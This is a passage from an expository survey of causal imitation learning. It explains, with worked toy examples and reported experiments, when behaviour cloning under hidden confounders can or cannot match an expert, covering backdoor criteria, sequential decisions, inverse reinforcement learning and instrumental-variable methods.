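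The clone with the worse outcomes predicts the expert's actions better. It makes the same choice as she does 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the clone that ignores W. People normally evaluate behaviour cloning by how well it predicts the expert's actions, and an engineer who compared the two clones this way would pick the one with the worse outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues then built a version of the highway experiment with continuous speeds, in which Z is the speed of the car in front and X is the speed of the expert's car. The set {Z} is admissible, but {Z, W} is not. They compared each imitator's outcomes with the expert's using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. Cloning on {Z} gave a distance of 0.0018, and cloning on {Z, W} gave 0.2937. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.2937 means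 that the imitator's chance of a good outcome differed from the expert's by about 15 percentage points.

Only the two speeds come from real traffic, taken from a set of drone recordings called highD. The researchers computed L from those speeds, drew the weather at random and made up the formulas for W and Y. They had found the underlying mechanisms by an automated search for a model in which using W would do the most harm. The experiment therefore confirms that the problem can occur with continuous data and neural networks, but it does not show how often real traffic has this structure or how large the effect would be.

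In a simulation by Tagor and colleagues, a robot ant crosses a maze in the wind. The imitator cannot observe which way its body faces, but it has a compass that responds to both the body's direction and the wind. When the wind differed from the wind in the demonstrations, a clone that ignored the compass reached the goal of the smaller maze in 77.9% of runs, and one that used it never did. The researchers also tracked three more elaborate imitation methods during training, when the wind was as the expert had experienced it. The versions with the compass did about as well as those without it, so the problem did not show up in the training results. In the highway model, by contrast, the extra feature does harm even if the weather stays the same.

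### When no set of features is enough

Now suppose that the left-hand car's braking also affects the outcome directly, perhaps because the car swerves when it brakes. This adds an arrow W → Y to the diagram. The imitator can then neither ignore W nor use it admissibly, because ignoring W leaves the path X ← L → W → Y open, while using W closes that path but opens X ← L → W ← U → Y.

Perhaps a cleverer policy could still succeed. The second half of the theorem rules this out, and the proof works by constructing a model in which every policy fails. One such model for this diagram makes L and U fair coins, with

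- X = L
- W = L xor U
- Y = not-X xor W xor U

The outcome is good exactly when X equals W xor U. That value is L, so the expert always succeeds. The imitator sees W, which shows only whether L and U differ. L is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every policy available to the imitator scores 0.5. One such model is enough to show that the outcome is not imitable.

Zhang and colleagues prove that they can always build such a model when there is no admissible set. They take all the available features that affect the outcome and treat everything unavailable as hidden. If these features fail the criterion, a chain of hidden causes must run from the action to the outcome, with an available feature at each link:

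X ↔ Z₁ ↔ Z₂ ↔ … ↔ Y

In this construction, each hidden cause is a fair coin, each variable is the xor of its inputs, and every coin reaches the outcome by exactly two routes. The xor of a coin with itself is always 0, so under the expert all the coins cancel and the outcome is always the same. When the imitator takes over, the coin behind the expert's action loses one of its two routes and no longer cancels. Each feature the imitator can see is the xor of at least two coins, and these features don't give it the information it needs to make that coin cancel.

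### When the numbers help

This construction needs a carefully balanced model, and an engineer's records may be inconsistent with such a model. Zhang and colleagues call an outcome practically imitable if some policy reproduces it in every model that fits both the diagram and the recorded frequencies. This condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary imitability because the policy doesn't have to work in models that would have produced different frequencies.

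Their example has the same diagram as the market trader's business, which defeated every imitator, but their numbers correspond to a trader in a sunnier town:

- The sun shines on 90% of days.
- Her hunch about the weather is right on 90% of days.
- Her supplier sends what she ordered on 90% of days.

These three things are independent. She sells out if her stock suits the weather, which happens when the hunch and the supplier are both right or both wrong, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An imitator with no hunches can order sunhats every day. It sells out when the sun shines and the supplier is right, or when it rains and the supplier is wrong, which also has probability 0.82.

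Ordinary cloning doesn't match the trader's outcomes here. She orders sunhats on 82% of days, and an imitator that orders them at random at the same rate sells out with probability 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70. The imitator has to order sunhats at a different rate to match her outcomes.

Whether an imitator can match the trader's results without her hunches depends on how often they are right. Umbrella orders sell out with probability 0.18 and sunhat orders with probability 0.82, so an imitator that mixes the two can sell out with any probability from 0.18 to 0.82. If her hunches were right on only 70% of days, she would sell out with probability 0.66, and an imitator would match her exactly by ordering sunhats 75% of the time. It would sell out more often by ordering sunhats every day, but then it would no longer be imitating her results. If her hunches were always right, she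 would sell out with probability 0.9, which no mix of the two orders can achieve.

**Surrogates and instruments.** The trader's imitator has to know how often she sells out, and outcomes are usually missing from the records. A recorded variable can sometimes take the outcome's place. Suppose we judge the trader by whether she is happy at the end of the day, which nobody writes down, and that her orders affect her happiness only through whether she sells out. An imitator that reproduces the distribution of sell-outs, S, then reproduces the distribution of happiness too:

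P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | s) · P(s | do(π))

Zhang and colleagues call S a surrogate if, once its value is known, the choice of action has no further bearing on the outcome.

The engineer must also be able to calculate from the records how a policy would affect the surrogate. Sometimes she can do this only for policies that ignore certain features, because using a feature that is a collider can make the effect impossible to calculate. A surrogate together with a set of policies whose effects on it are identifiable is called an instrument. (Instrumental variables in economics are something else.) For two actions, 0 and 1, and a surrogate with two values, the probability of choosing action 1 must be

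π(1) = [P(s) − P(s | do(0))] / [P(s | do(1)) − P(s | do(0))]

If this value is not between 0 and 1, the expert's results are outside the range these policies can reach. The paper's algorithm searches for instruments and solves for a policy. Any policy it returns is correct, but a failed search does not prove that no correct policy exists.

The researchers generated 100,000 random models with the trader's diagram and found that about half were practically imitable. That figure depends on drawing the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and there is no reason to expect real environments to follow that distribution.

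Zhang and colleagues tested the method on more complicated data. They took another small model with this diagram and replaced the variable between action and surrogate, which corresponds to the stock on the stall, with pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. A picture of a 1 stood for "true" and a picture of a 0 for "false", so the imitator had to deal with 784 pixel values instead of a single yes or no.

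Summing over all possible pictures is impractical, so they trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot distinguish from the real records. They gave each variable its own generating network, connected the networks as in the diagram, and tried out policies in the resulting model. The policy they found gave outcomes at an L1 distance of 0.0634 from the expert's, compared with 0.1900 for an imitator that copied the expert's overall action frequencies. They ran the test 16 times and discarded three runs in which the picture-generating networks had collapsed, so the averages overstate the method's reliability. The relationships between the variables were again synthetic.

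### Influences that come and go

An arrow in a causal diagram means that one variable affects another in at least some situations. Jamshidi and colleagues ask what an imitator gains by knowing which situations those are. In their example, a driver normally adjusts her speed to the speed limit, which is missing from the records and also affects the outcome. In heavy traffic, her speed no longer depends on the limit. They call this a context-specific independence and label the arrow from the speed limit to her speed with the context in which it disappears, heavy traffic.

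An imitator that does not know the limit can therefore match her in heavy traffic, but not on a clear road. The outcome as a whole is imitable only if every context has an admissible set, though the set can differ between contexts. Suppose we judge the driver by her journey time. On a clear road, this might depend only on her own speed. In heavy traffic, the limit might affect how the other cars move and so how long she takes. The hidden path from action to outcome through the speed limit would then always lack one of its two arrows, and an imitator that knew only how heavy the traffic was could match her journey times. The ordinary diagram shows both arrows, so it would wrongly suggest that this was impossible.

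Jamshidi and colleagues prove that imitation always requires an admissible set in every context. This is also sufficient if nothing affects the variables that define the contexts except other such variables. Checking can take a long time because the number of contexts may grow exponentially. They show that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large case quickly. In randomly generated diagrams, knowing about three context variables still made a noticeably larger share of outcomes imitable.

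Contexts can also help with surrogates. Suppose a company normally sets prices according to demand, which is unrecorded, but sets them independently of demand during a recession. Data from the recession then show how prices affect sales, undistorted by demand. If customers respond to prices the same way at other times, an imitator can use these data to predict sales under any pricing policy. On synthetic data from a model of this kind, the expert's average outcome was 1.367 and the new method's was 1.358. Two clones scored 1.194 and 1.193. One copied the overall frequency of each action and the other also used a recorded cause of the action, so the extra feature made practically no difference.

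### Learning from someone else's sensors

The imitators so far have learned from records of the same features that they later use. But a drone's recording of a human driver may be much less precise than what the driver saw or what a self-driving car will see. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, distinguish between the expert's sensors, the recording sensors and the imitator's sensors. They assume that the engineer knows how the recording sensors respond to the real situation, for instance from calibration tests.

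Suppose a driver brakes exactly when the tail light ahead is on, which is half the time, and the drone's camera reads the light correctly 90% of the time. In the records, she brakes 90% of the time when the light appears on and 10% of the time when it appears off. A clone that learns these frequencies and then drives with a perfect camera will fail to brake for one lit tail light in ten.

The engineer can correct for the camera. Let b₁ be the probability that the light is on and the driver brakes, and b₀ the probability that it is off and she brakes. The recorded frequencies give two equations:

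0.45 = 0.9 b₁ + 0.1 b₀

0.05 = 0.1 b₁ + 0.9 b₀

The solution is b₁ = 0.5 and b₀ = 0. The light is on half the time, so the driver must brake whenever it is on and never when it is off. Etesami and Geiger use equations of this kind for any finite number of sensor readings. If the drone could not see tail lights, there would be only one equation, b₁ + b₀ = 0.5, which would also fit a driver who brakes only when the light is off. In their simulated imitation test, the recording left out the other car's indicator light, so they had to supply part of the strategy the imitator was supposed to learn, by adding a condition on how it may respond to that light.

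For sensors with continuous readings, they give an approximate policy that averages the clone's choices over the readings the camera might have produced. In the tail-light example, this policy would brake for a lit tail light with probability 0.82, when the correct probability is 1. They prove that the error cannot exceed a measure of how much information about the expert's action her sensors would add to the recording.

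They also have an exact result for linear relationships, but it concerns the effects of actions, not the expert's policy. It applies if the recorded readings are a known, invertible linear function of the true situation plus noise of known size, and if the later outcome is also recorded and depends linearly on the situation and action. The engineer can then recover exactly how actions affect outcomes and choose actions to suit her own goals. In tests on highD speeds and distances with artificially distorted readings, the exact method did better than a simpler averaging method once there were enough data, though its results varied more from sample to sample.

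### Who supplies the diagram?

All but the last group of these methods start with a causal diagram specific to the task, and even Etesami and Geiger assume a fixed diagram and known sensors. An engineer who has only recordings may reasonably object that she doesn't know the diagram, and that if she did, she would already understand most of what the expert does.

The recordings often can't show whether the imitator should use a feature. The left-hand car's braking (W) is an example, if we leave aside the speed of the car in front. If W only shares a hidden cause with the outcome Y (W ↔ Y), the imitator should ignore W. If W affects Y and shares no hidden cause with it (W → Y), the imitator must use W. If W both affects Y and shares a hidden cause with it, no policy is guaranteed to work. The three diagrams differ only in how W relates to Y, and Y isn't recorded, so all three fit any data on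 W and X equally well.

In their response to reviewers, Zhang and colleagues defended the assumption by comparing it with the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning, which require the engineer to know the form of the reward function and the imitator to observe all the relevant inputs. They argued that a diagram with an unrecorded outcome is more general and requires only qualitative knowledge, such as whether a car's braking can affect safety, but not how strongly.

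This is a good answer to someone who believes that ordinary cloning makes no causal assumptions. An engineer who gives a clone every recorded feature and expects it to match the expert also assumes a causal diagram, one in which those features block every hidden path. But the answer does not help her find the right diagram, and later work still requires one. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on knowing the diagram. Jamshidi and colleagues need both the diagram and the contexts in which its arrows disappear, and they note that observational data can reveal only some of these contexts.

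The engineer can manage with less knowledge in two ways. If she can try out both clones and have someone judge the results, she can often tell from the outcomes whether using W was a mistake. She can also fit the drone with a camera that records tail lights. Both {L} and {L, W} are admissible in all three diagrams, so she no longer needs to know how the left-hand car's braking relates to the outcome. She still needs to know that the driver was reacting only to the tail light.

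## Matching an expert over a sequence of decisions

A drive involves many decisions, and each one changes the situations the driver faces later. A second after braking, a driver who brakes early has a different gap ahead of her than one who brakes late. The π-backdoor criterion does not account for this, because it is a test of whether an imitator can take over one action while everything else continues as before.

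If the imitator has all the expert's features at every step, this causes no difficulty. Suppose the expert takes actions X₁ to Xₙ, the imitator observes every parent of each action in time to use it, and no two-headed arrow points to any action. (Earlier actions can be parents of later ones.) The joint probability then has one factor for each action and a remaining factor Q for everything else:

P(all variables) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ) · Q

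An imitator that chooses each action with the same probability as the expert in every situation also produces each sequence of events as often as the expert does. If the expert brakes late, closes the gap and then swerves on one drive in fifty, the imitator will too, on average.

The difficulty comes when the imitator has only some of the expert's features.

### Two switches and a missing phone call

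Kumor and colleagues show how this can go wrong with only two actions. U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coins, and

- X₁ = U₁
- Z = U₁ xor U₂
- X₂ = Z
- Y = not (X₁ xor X₂ xor U₂)

A corridor light with a switch at each end fits these functions. The light is on when the switches are in different positions. Each evening a supervisor decides whether it should be on (U₂). She picks a position for the north switch at random (U₁) and phones the guard to tell him. Later she leaves him a note (Z) with the south switch position that will make the light match her decision. The guard follows both instructions, so he always succeeds.

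An imitator has records of the notes and the switches, but it gets no phone call. If it sets the north switch at random and follows the note for the south switch, the light is right only when its random choice matches what the supervisor would have said, which is half the time. The supervisor's phone instruction is random, so the note is equally likely to give either position whether or not the light should be on. Every policy the imitator could use therefore scores 0.5, compared with 1 for the guard.

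The second decision is easy to imitate by itself. Its only parent is the note, and if the guard still set the north switch, an imitator that followed the note would get the light right every time.

The sequential backdoor criterion of Judea Pearl and James Robins (1995), a standard test from causal inference, doesn't detect the problem here. The test for X₁ removes the arrows into X₂, as if someone had fixed the south switch in advance. Apart from the effect of X₁ itself, the only path left between X₁ and Y is X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, and the collider Z blocks it. X₂ also passes, because the note blocks its paths. But the imitator instead sets the south switch by following the note, which leaves open the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y.

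### Repairing an earlier mistake

Checking the decisions one at a time can also make imitation look impossible when it isn't. Suppose the market trader now keeps both umbrellas and sunhats in a storeroom. In the evening, following her hunch about the weather, she tells an assistant which crate to leave by the door (X₁). In the morning the sky shows what the weather will be (Z), but she doesn't look up. She loads the crate by the door (W) into her van (X₂), and she sells out if her goods suit the weather. The hunch is always right, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. The diagram is

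X₁ → W → X₂ → Y ← Z, with X₁ ↔ Z

An imitator without hunches can only guess which crate to choose in the evening. If the trader then loaded that crate, she would sell out half the time, so the first decision is not imitable by itself. For the second decision, the crate by the door is an admissible feature, and the trader uses it. An imitator that makes both decisions and loads the crate by the door also sells out half the time.

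But her records show that she loaded sunhats whenever the sky was clear and umbrellas whenever it wasn't. An imitator that learns her loading decision from the sky sells out every day, whichever crate is by the door. It succeeds by using the sky, which she never looked at, instead of her own feature. It matches her outcomes but not her choices, because it has the wrong crate by the door on half its evenings.

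Giving the imitator every available feature would not help. Suppose the assistant occasionally puts out the wrong crate. On those days the crate by the door does not match the sky, and the records show the trader loading that crate. A clone with access to both features would learn to follow the crate and ignore the sky.

### Checking from the last action backwards

The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues covers both cases. The engineer proposes a set of features for each action, all of them available in time. To check an action, she redraws the diagram as it will be when the imitator makes all the later decisions. She deletes the arrows into each later action and draws new ones from the imitator's features. The action passes if, in the redrawn diagram, either

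- its features satisfy the ordinary π-backdoor criterion, or
- no chain of forward arrows leads from the action to the outcome.

If every action passes, cloning each one on its own features reproduces the distribution of outcomes.

For the trader's imitator, the engineer proposes using the sky as the input to the loading decision and no input for the evening decision. Conditioning on the sky blocks the path X₂ ← W ← X₁ ↔ Z → Y, so the loading decision passes. In the redrawn diagram, the arrow into X₂ comes from the sky instead of the crate. The evening decision now affects only which crate is by the door, and that affects nothing else, so the evening decision passes by the second condition.

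For the guard's imitator, any set that works for the south switch must include the note. The redrawn diagram then contains the open path through the note, and the imitator can't block it because the note arrives after the north switch is set. The north switch also affects the light directly, so neither condition holds.

The proof works backwards from the last decision. At first, the expert makes every decision except the last. By the single-decision theorem, an imitator with an admissible set can take over that decision without changing the distribution of outcomes. This combination of expert and imitator then becomes the expert to be copied, and the imitator takes over the second-last decision in the same way, and so on back to the first. At each stage the engineer can still use the frequencies in the original records, because replacing a later decision does not change what happened before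 it.

### How FINDOX chooses the features

The features chosen for one action can rule out every choice of features for an earlier one. If the trader still gave the evening instructions herself, an imitator could clone the loading decision from the crate, the instruction or the sky. But if it has to make both decisions, only the sky works. The number of possible feature sets grows exponentially, so trying every combination would take too long. Kumor and colleagues' algorithm, FINDOX, avoids this search and runs in polynomial time.

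FINDOX goes backwards through the recorded variables and builds up a collection. Apart from some of the actions themselves, the collection contains variables that will stop affecting the outcome once the imitator acts. In the trader's case it

1. adds the loading decision, because the crate by the door is a valid feature for it,
2. adds the crate, because it affects only the loading decision, which could use the evening instruction instead,
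3. skips the sky, because the weather affects sales directly, and
4. adds the evening instruction, because it affects only the crate, and the loading decision could use the sky instead.

It repeats these passes until the collection stops growing. The engineer then takes the smallest set of variables that separates the collection from all the others. Here, that set contains only the sky. In general, each action uses the variables in this set that are available when that action is chosen, together with certain earlier actions.

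A valid choice of features exists if and only if FINDOX returns every action. For the guard's diagram, it returns only the second action. Kumor and colleagues conclude that the expert must keep control of the first action but can leave the second to the imitator.

Tagor and colleagues consider the full criterion infeasible to compute for tasks with a thousand or more steps, even with an efficient algorithm. It also gives the imitator too many features to learn from, so they apply it to a short window of recent steps. Using a short window is correct if influences reach only a limited number of steps ahead and the same mechanisms operate at every step.

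### Why the criterion is necessary

Kumor and colleagues prove that the outcome is not imitable if no choice of features passes. As in the single-decision proof, they construct a model in which every policy fails. Such a model is sometimes easy to construct. For example, if the trader had to load her van before dawn, the imitator would know nothing about the weather at either decision and would sell out half the time.

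A harder case is a game with two boxes, each containing a coin that shows heads or tails at random. The contestant picks a box (X₁). The host then opens one box and shows her the coin inside, and she calls "heads" or "tails" (X₂). She wins if her call matches the coin in the box she picked. Before she picks, an accomplice tells her which box the host will open, so she picks that one and always wins.

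An imitator without an accomplice picks the right box half the time and wins. The other half of the time, it sees the wrong coin and has to guess, so it wins 75% of games overall. The fair coins and xor functions from the guard's example would not defeat it in this diagram, because it could use what it sees after the first action to choose a second action that makes up for a wrong first one. The two boxes prevent this because one coin reveals nothing about the other.

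As with the single-decision criterion, a policy that works for the engineer's actual data may still exist when the outcome is not imitable.

### Using as many of the expert's features as possible

An engineer who believed that shared features lead to a shared strategy would probably give the imitator as many of the expert's own features as it could observe. Kumor and colleagues call this approach "observed parents". They compared it with three others: using every available feature, applying the π-backdoor criterion to each decision separately, and applying their sequential criterion. For each of four causal diagrams, all with two actions, they generated 10,000 random models with discrete variables and cloned the expert in each way. These are the average absolute differences between the expert's and the imitator's average outcomes:

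| Diagram | Sequential criterion | Separate decisions | Observed parents | All available features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Using Z misleads the imitator | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 2. The expert does not use Z, but the imitator must | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3. A later action can repair an earlier mistake | 0.04% | "not imitable" | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4. The guard's diagram | "not imitable" | "not imitable" | 0.19% | 0.19% |

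Errors of about 0.04% or 0.05% come from sampling. Using the observed parents worked well in the first diagram, but its error was four times the sequential criterion's in the second and almost seven times in the third. Using all available features worked well in the second diagram but poorly in the first. Neither approach reveals that the expert can't be matched in the fourth.

All these errors are tiny. An average difference of 0.27% is fewer than three good outcomes in a thousand, and few engineers would redesign a system to avoid it. The trader's imitator lost half its sales by following the crate, so why did the same mistake do so little harm in the random models?

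With two-valued variables, we can calculate the error exactly for a diagram like the trader's. An imitator that follows the crate loads each kind of goods as often as she does, but without regard to the weather. If yₓz is the chance of a good outcome when X₂ = x and Z = z, the expert's advantage is

[P(X₂ = 1, Z = 1) − P(X₂ = 1) · P(Z = 1)] × [y₁₁ + y₀₀ − y₁₀ − y₀₁]

The first bracket, which is at most 0.25, measures how closely the expert's action follows Z. The second, which is at most 2, measures how much the outcome depends on whether the action matches Z. The trader reaches both limits, which gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In a random model both brackets are usually small. The first is especially small because the hidden cause has to influence both Z and the first action, the first action has to influence the second action, and the association weakens at each link.

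A randomly generated expert also has no skill, so its actions fit the situation only by accident. People usually imitate experts whose actions do fit the situation, in tasks where this matters. If the trader's hunches were right on only 80% of days, the imitator would still lose 30 percentage points (0.15 × 2) by following the crate. The danger is therefore probably greater for imitators of skilled experts with hidden information than in the random models. The random models' errors also vary a lot. In the third diagram, the reported spread for observed parents, 0.40%, is larger than the average error.

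Adversarial models also matter because the engineer has to rely on a single world, and she can't tell from her records whether it resembles a typical random model or the trader's storeroom. A small average error across random models doesn't guarantee a small error in her world. But adversarial models don't show how often large errors occur in practice. Kumor and colleagues also tested the methods on highway data from highD, altered to fit an adversarial diagram. The imitator came close to the expert when it used the sequential criterion, but it was biased when it used the observed parents or all available features. As in the earlier highway experiment, the researchers had designed the causal structure to produce this difference.

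### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

Cloning on admissible features can match the expert but can't beat her, and it has nothing to offer when no admissible features exist. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address both limits by treating imitation as a game between the imitator and nature. The imitator chooses a policy. Nature then chooses, from all the models that fit the diagram and the records, the one in which the imitator falls furthest short of the expert:

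worst-case gap = min over policies, max over models, of E[Y] − E[Y | do(π)]

E stands for an average. If the gap is zero, the imitator's best policy does at least as well as the expert in every model that fits. If the gap is negative, the imitator is certain to do better. If it is positive, the imitator isn't guaranteed to match the expert.

Searching through every possible model is impractical, but the game becomes manageable if records that included the outcome would be enough to determine the effect of every policy. Nature then chooses only a reward function r, which gives the average outcome for each combination of relevant actions and features. The gap is the sum, over all combinations, of r times the difference between how often the expert and the imitator produce that combination. Existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can solve this version.

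One way to meet this condition is to use admissible sets from which no feature can be removed. Superfluous features don't prevent cloning, but they can make the effects of other policies impossible to calculate. The condition can also hold when no admissible set exists, as with the trader who orders her stock from a supplier. In her case, the front-door formula gives the effect of every policy.

In the sunnier version of her town, she orders umbrellas on 18% of days. Consider an imitator that always orders sunhats. On the days when she would have done the same, their results don't differ on average. On the other days, the chance that umbrellas arrive is 0.9 for her and 0.1 for the imitator, so her overall advantage is

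0.18 × 0.8 × (chance that umbrellas sell out − chance that sunhats sell out)

where both chances refer to the days when she orders umbrellas. An engineer who knows nothing about sales has to allow for an advantage of up to 0.144. If she knows that sunhats sell at least as well as umbrellas even on those days, the advantage can't be positive, and the imitator is guaranteed to do as well as the trader. (In that town, the two in fact perform equally well.) The guarantee comes from knowledge about the outcome that the records don't contain.

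The experiments of Ruan and colleagues are consistent with this. In simulations with two successive decisions, cloning on admissible features matched the expert. The game-based method did better than the expert because the researchers had also given it information about the form of the reward. Ordinary cloning and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did not match the expert.

### When hidden causes act at every step

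*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, studies imitation when a hidden confounder affects the expert's action at every step. It uses a standard model of repeated decisions, in which a state sums up the situation at each step. The state and the action, together with some noise, determine both an immediate reward and the next state. The imitator sees the state, but the expert also responds to part of the noise, which the imitator does not see.

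The records then usually can't determine what an action would achieve, but they do limit it, and calculating such limits is called partial identification. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In some state the expert chooses an action on a fraction p of occasions and then earns r on average. Nobody knows what the action would have earned on the other occasions, so its true average reward lies between

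p · r and p · r + (1 − p)

For example, suppose a driver in a certain state brakes 80% of the time, earning 0.9 on average, and holds her speed the other 20%, earning 0.5 on average. Her overall average is 0.82. Always braking would earn between 0.72 and 0.92 on average, and always holding speed would earn between 0.10 and 0.90. In the worst case, the driver's hidden information is so good that whenever she chose one action, the other would have earned nothing. No policy that sees only the state could then average more than 0.72.

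Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden confounders can affect both the rewards and the next states, and every combination of values occurs with positive probability, then there is always a model that fits the records but in which every policy does worse than the expert from every state. They also generated 1,000 random models of this kind, and the imitators consistently failed to match the experts.

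If the hidden confounder affects only the rewards or only the next states, the imitator can use the limits on whichever part the records don't determine to choose the policy with the best worst case. That policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert only if its worst-case gap is zero or negative. In a single decision with confounded rewards, like the driver's, the worst-case gap is always positive when both actions earn something. Over several steps, the imitator can sometimes make up for the loss by steering towards states in which the expert earned more.

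Both versions were tested in simulation. In a driving task, the expert knew about something the imitator could not observe, like a slippery road, that affected only the rewards. The worst-case method earned more than ordinary cloning or a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. It also did best in a simulation based on intensive-care records, where hidden factors affected both the treatment and the patient's next state. Beating other methods in simulation is a weaker result than the guarantee, which depends on the size of the gap.

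Researchers have since looked for assumptions under which an imitator can learn more from the records. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish variables that only the expert observes from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator observes. They use the recorded history as an instrumental variable and derive an upper limit on how much worse the resulting policy can perform than the expert.

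## Hidden influences on the expert, and what history reveals about them

Shao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden influence, using the example of an airline that wants to imitate the manager who sets its ticket prices. When she chooses a profit margin for each flight, she knows about holidays and events that the records leave out. This is privileged information, which the expert has and the imitator lacks. Operating costs then raise or lower the final price, but she doesn't know them when she sets the margin. These costs are confounding noise, which neither the expert nor the imitator sees. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, makes the same distinction.

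An imitator should try to work out what the manager knew about the holidays, because her choices depend on them for good reason. It should avoid copying the effects of the costs, which were never part of her strategy.

### Noise that neither of them sees

Confounding noise provides the cleanest counterexample to the claim that shared features lead to a shared strategy, because the expert and the imitator can have exactly the same features. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, describe a pilot who tries to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. In a simple version, the records show how far the drone is to the right of the line at each step (s) and how far it then moves to the right (a):

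s_t = e_t + u_(t−1)

a_t = θ · s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)

Here u_t is a gust that starts at step t and still blows at the next step, and e_t is everything else that has moved the drone off the line. The pilot's rule is θ · s_t. If θ is −1, he steers straight back to the line. The terms e_t, u_t and u_(t−1) are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

A clone that fits a straight line to the recorded positions and movements gets the slope

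cov(a_t, s_t) / var(s_t) = (2θ + 1) / 2 = θ + 0.5

The clone therefore copies a pilot whose θ is −1 as one whose θ is −0.5. When the drone is to the right of the line, a gust has probably pushed it there and is still blowing. The recorded movement back to the left is then smaller than the correction the pilot intended, so the clone learns to correct only half the error, however many recordings it is trained on.

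The mistake makes the clone fly less accurately than the pilot. Suppose each movement adds to the drone's position. The pilot's steering cancels the old position, so the new one consists only of the last two gusts and has a variance of 2. In this case, e_t is the older gust, u_(t−2). The clone removes only half of the old position at each step, and in the same wind its variance settles at 4. Its average squared distance from the line is therefore twice the pilot's.

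As with the clone that used the left-hand car's braking, the worse policy predicts the recorded movements better. Its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 2 for the pilot's own rule.

In this example, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. The market trader's hunch also made premise 2 false, but it gave her useful knowledge that her imitator lacked, whereas the pilot's imitator knows everything the pilot knows.

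An engineer who can record the movements of the pilot's control stick should do so, because they would show θ directly. But the records often contain only the result after noise has affected it. Swamy and colleagues list other examples, such as the price after costs or the treatment an intensive-care patient actually received.

### Past positions as instruments

Economists have a method for this problem, which uses an instrumental variable. (It is unrelated to the instruments of Zhang and colleagues.) To learn how the state affects the action, we need a third variable that

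- is independent of the hidden noise in the action,
- affects the action only through the state, and
- is correlated with the state.

Swamy and colleagues use the previous state. The drone's previous position can't depend on gusts that had not yet started, and the pilot reacts only to where the drone is now. It is also correlated with the present position, because one gust contributed to both. In the drone example, the slope becomes

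cov(a_t, s_(t−1)) / cov(s_t, s_(t−1)) = −1 / 1 = −1

which is the pilot's true rule. To see why, assume that the gusts follow a bell curve and consider all the moments when the drone was 2 metres to the right one step earlier. It is now 1 metre to the right on average, and its next movement is 1 metre to the left on average. The newer gusts were equally likely to blow either way, so they cancel out and leave the pilot's correction.

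The calculation works only because the noise adds to the action. That assumption lets Swamy and colleagues recover the expert's rule in cases that fail the graphical tests of Zhang, Kumor and their colleagues. If gusts instead changed how strongly the pilot's controls worked, the calculation would fail.

Two algorithms, DoubIL and ResiduIL, handle nonlinear relationships. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone and uses a simulator to predict where it would go from each past state. It then fits a policy that links these simulated states to the expert's recorded next actions, so that no single gust affects both. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains an opponent model to predict, from the past state, the difference between the expert's action and the imitator's, and trains the imitator against it until the opponent can't predict any of the difference.

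In simulated landing and running tasks, the researchers added noise that affected two successive actions. Both algorithms came closer to the expert's rule than cloning did, and in the running tasks they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data.

Comparing the two kinds of policy also tests for hidden noise, because the difference between them in any state is the average noise in that state. For the drone, the difference is −0.5s − (−s) = 0.5s, so when the drone is 1 metre to the right, the wind pushes it another half metre to the right on average.

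The engineer has to know how long each gust lasts. If gusts last three steps instead of two, ordinary regression gives a slope of −0.33. Using the previous position as the instrument gives −0.5, which is still wrong because one of the gusts that produced that position is still blowing. Using the position two steps back gives the correct slope of −1.

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) makes the same point about noise that affects three successive actions, and mentions a driver who stays distracted through several encounters in traffic. Its method, C2L, allows the noise to affect any number of actions.

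Going further back weakens the instrument. In the drone example, if a gust lasts n steps, the most recent valid instrument has a correlation of only 1/n with the present position. With gusts of 20 steps, the correlation is 0.05, so the engineer needs far more data to estimate the slope reliably.

### When a memory can replace the expert's knowledge

Privileged information causes problems because the imitator lacks it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast, using only the current camera image, will mix their icy-day and dry-day speeds.

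But the car can learn about the ice as it drives. If it brakes gently and the wheels slip, the road is probably icy, and the car can remember this for the rest of the journey. An imitator with memory may therefore come to act like the expert, even though it never observes the expert's feature.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the hidden information, which they call the context, stays the same throughout an episode. The imitator can then match the expert's average results in the long run if

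- its observations eventually reveal enough about the context, and
- it can recover from the mistakes it makes before then.

The market trader's hunches fail the first condition if each day's weather is independent of the last, because remembering past days would not help her imitator predict tomorrow's weather. A mountain road with no barrier could fail the second, because an imitator that discovers the ice by sliding off the edge cannot use what it has learned.

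The standard of success is also weaker than in the earlier theorems, because it only requires the imitator's average shortfall to go to zero. An imitator that makes five more mistakes than the expert and then matches her perfectly averages 0.05 extra mistakes per round over 100 rounds and 0.005 over 1,000, so it meets the standard without reproducing her first few choices.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

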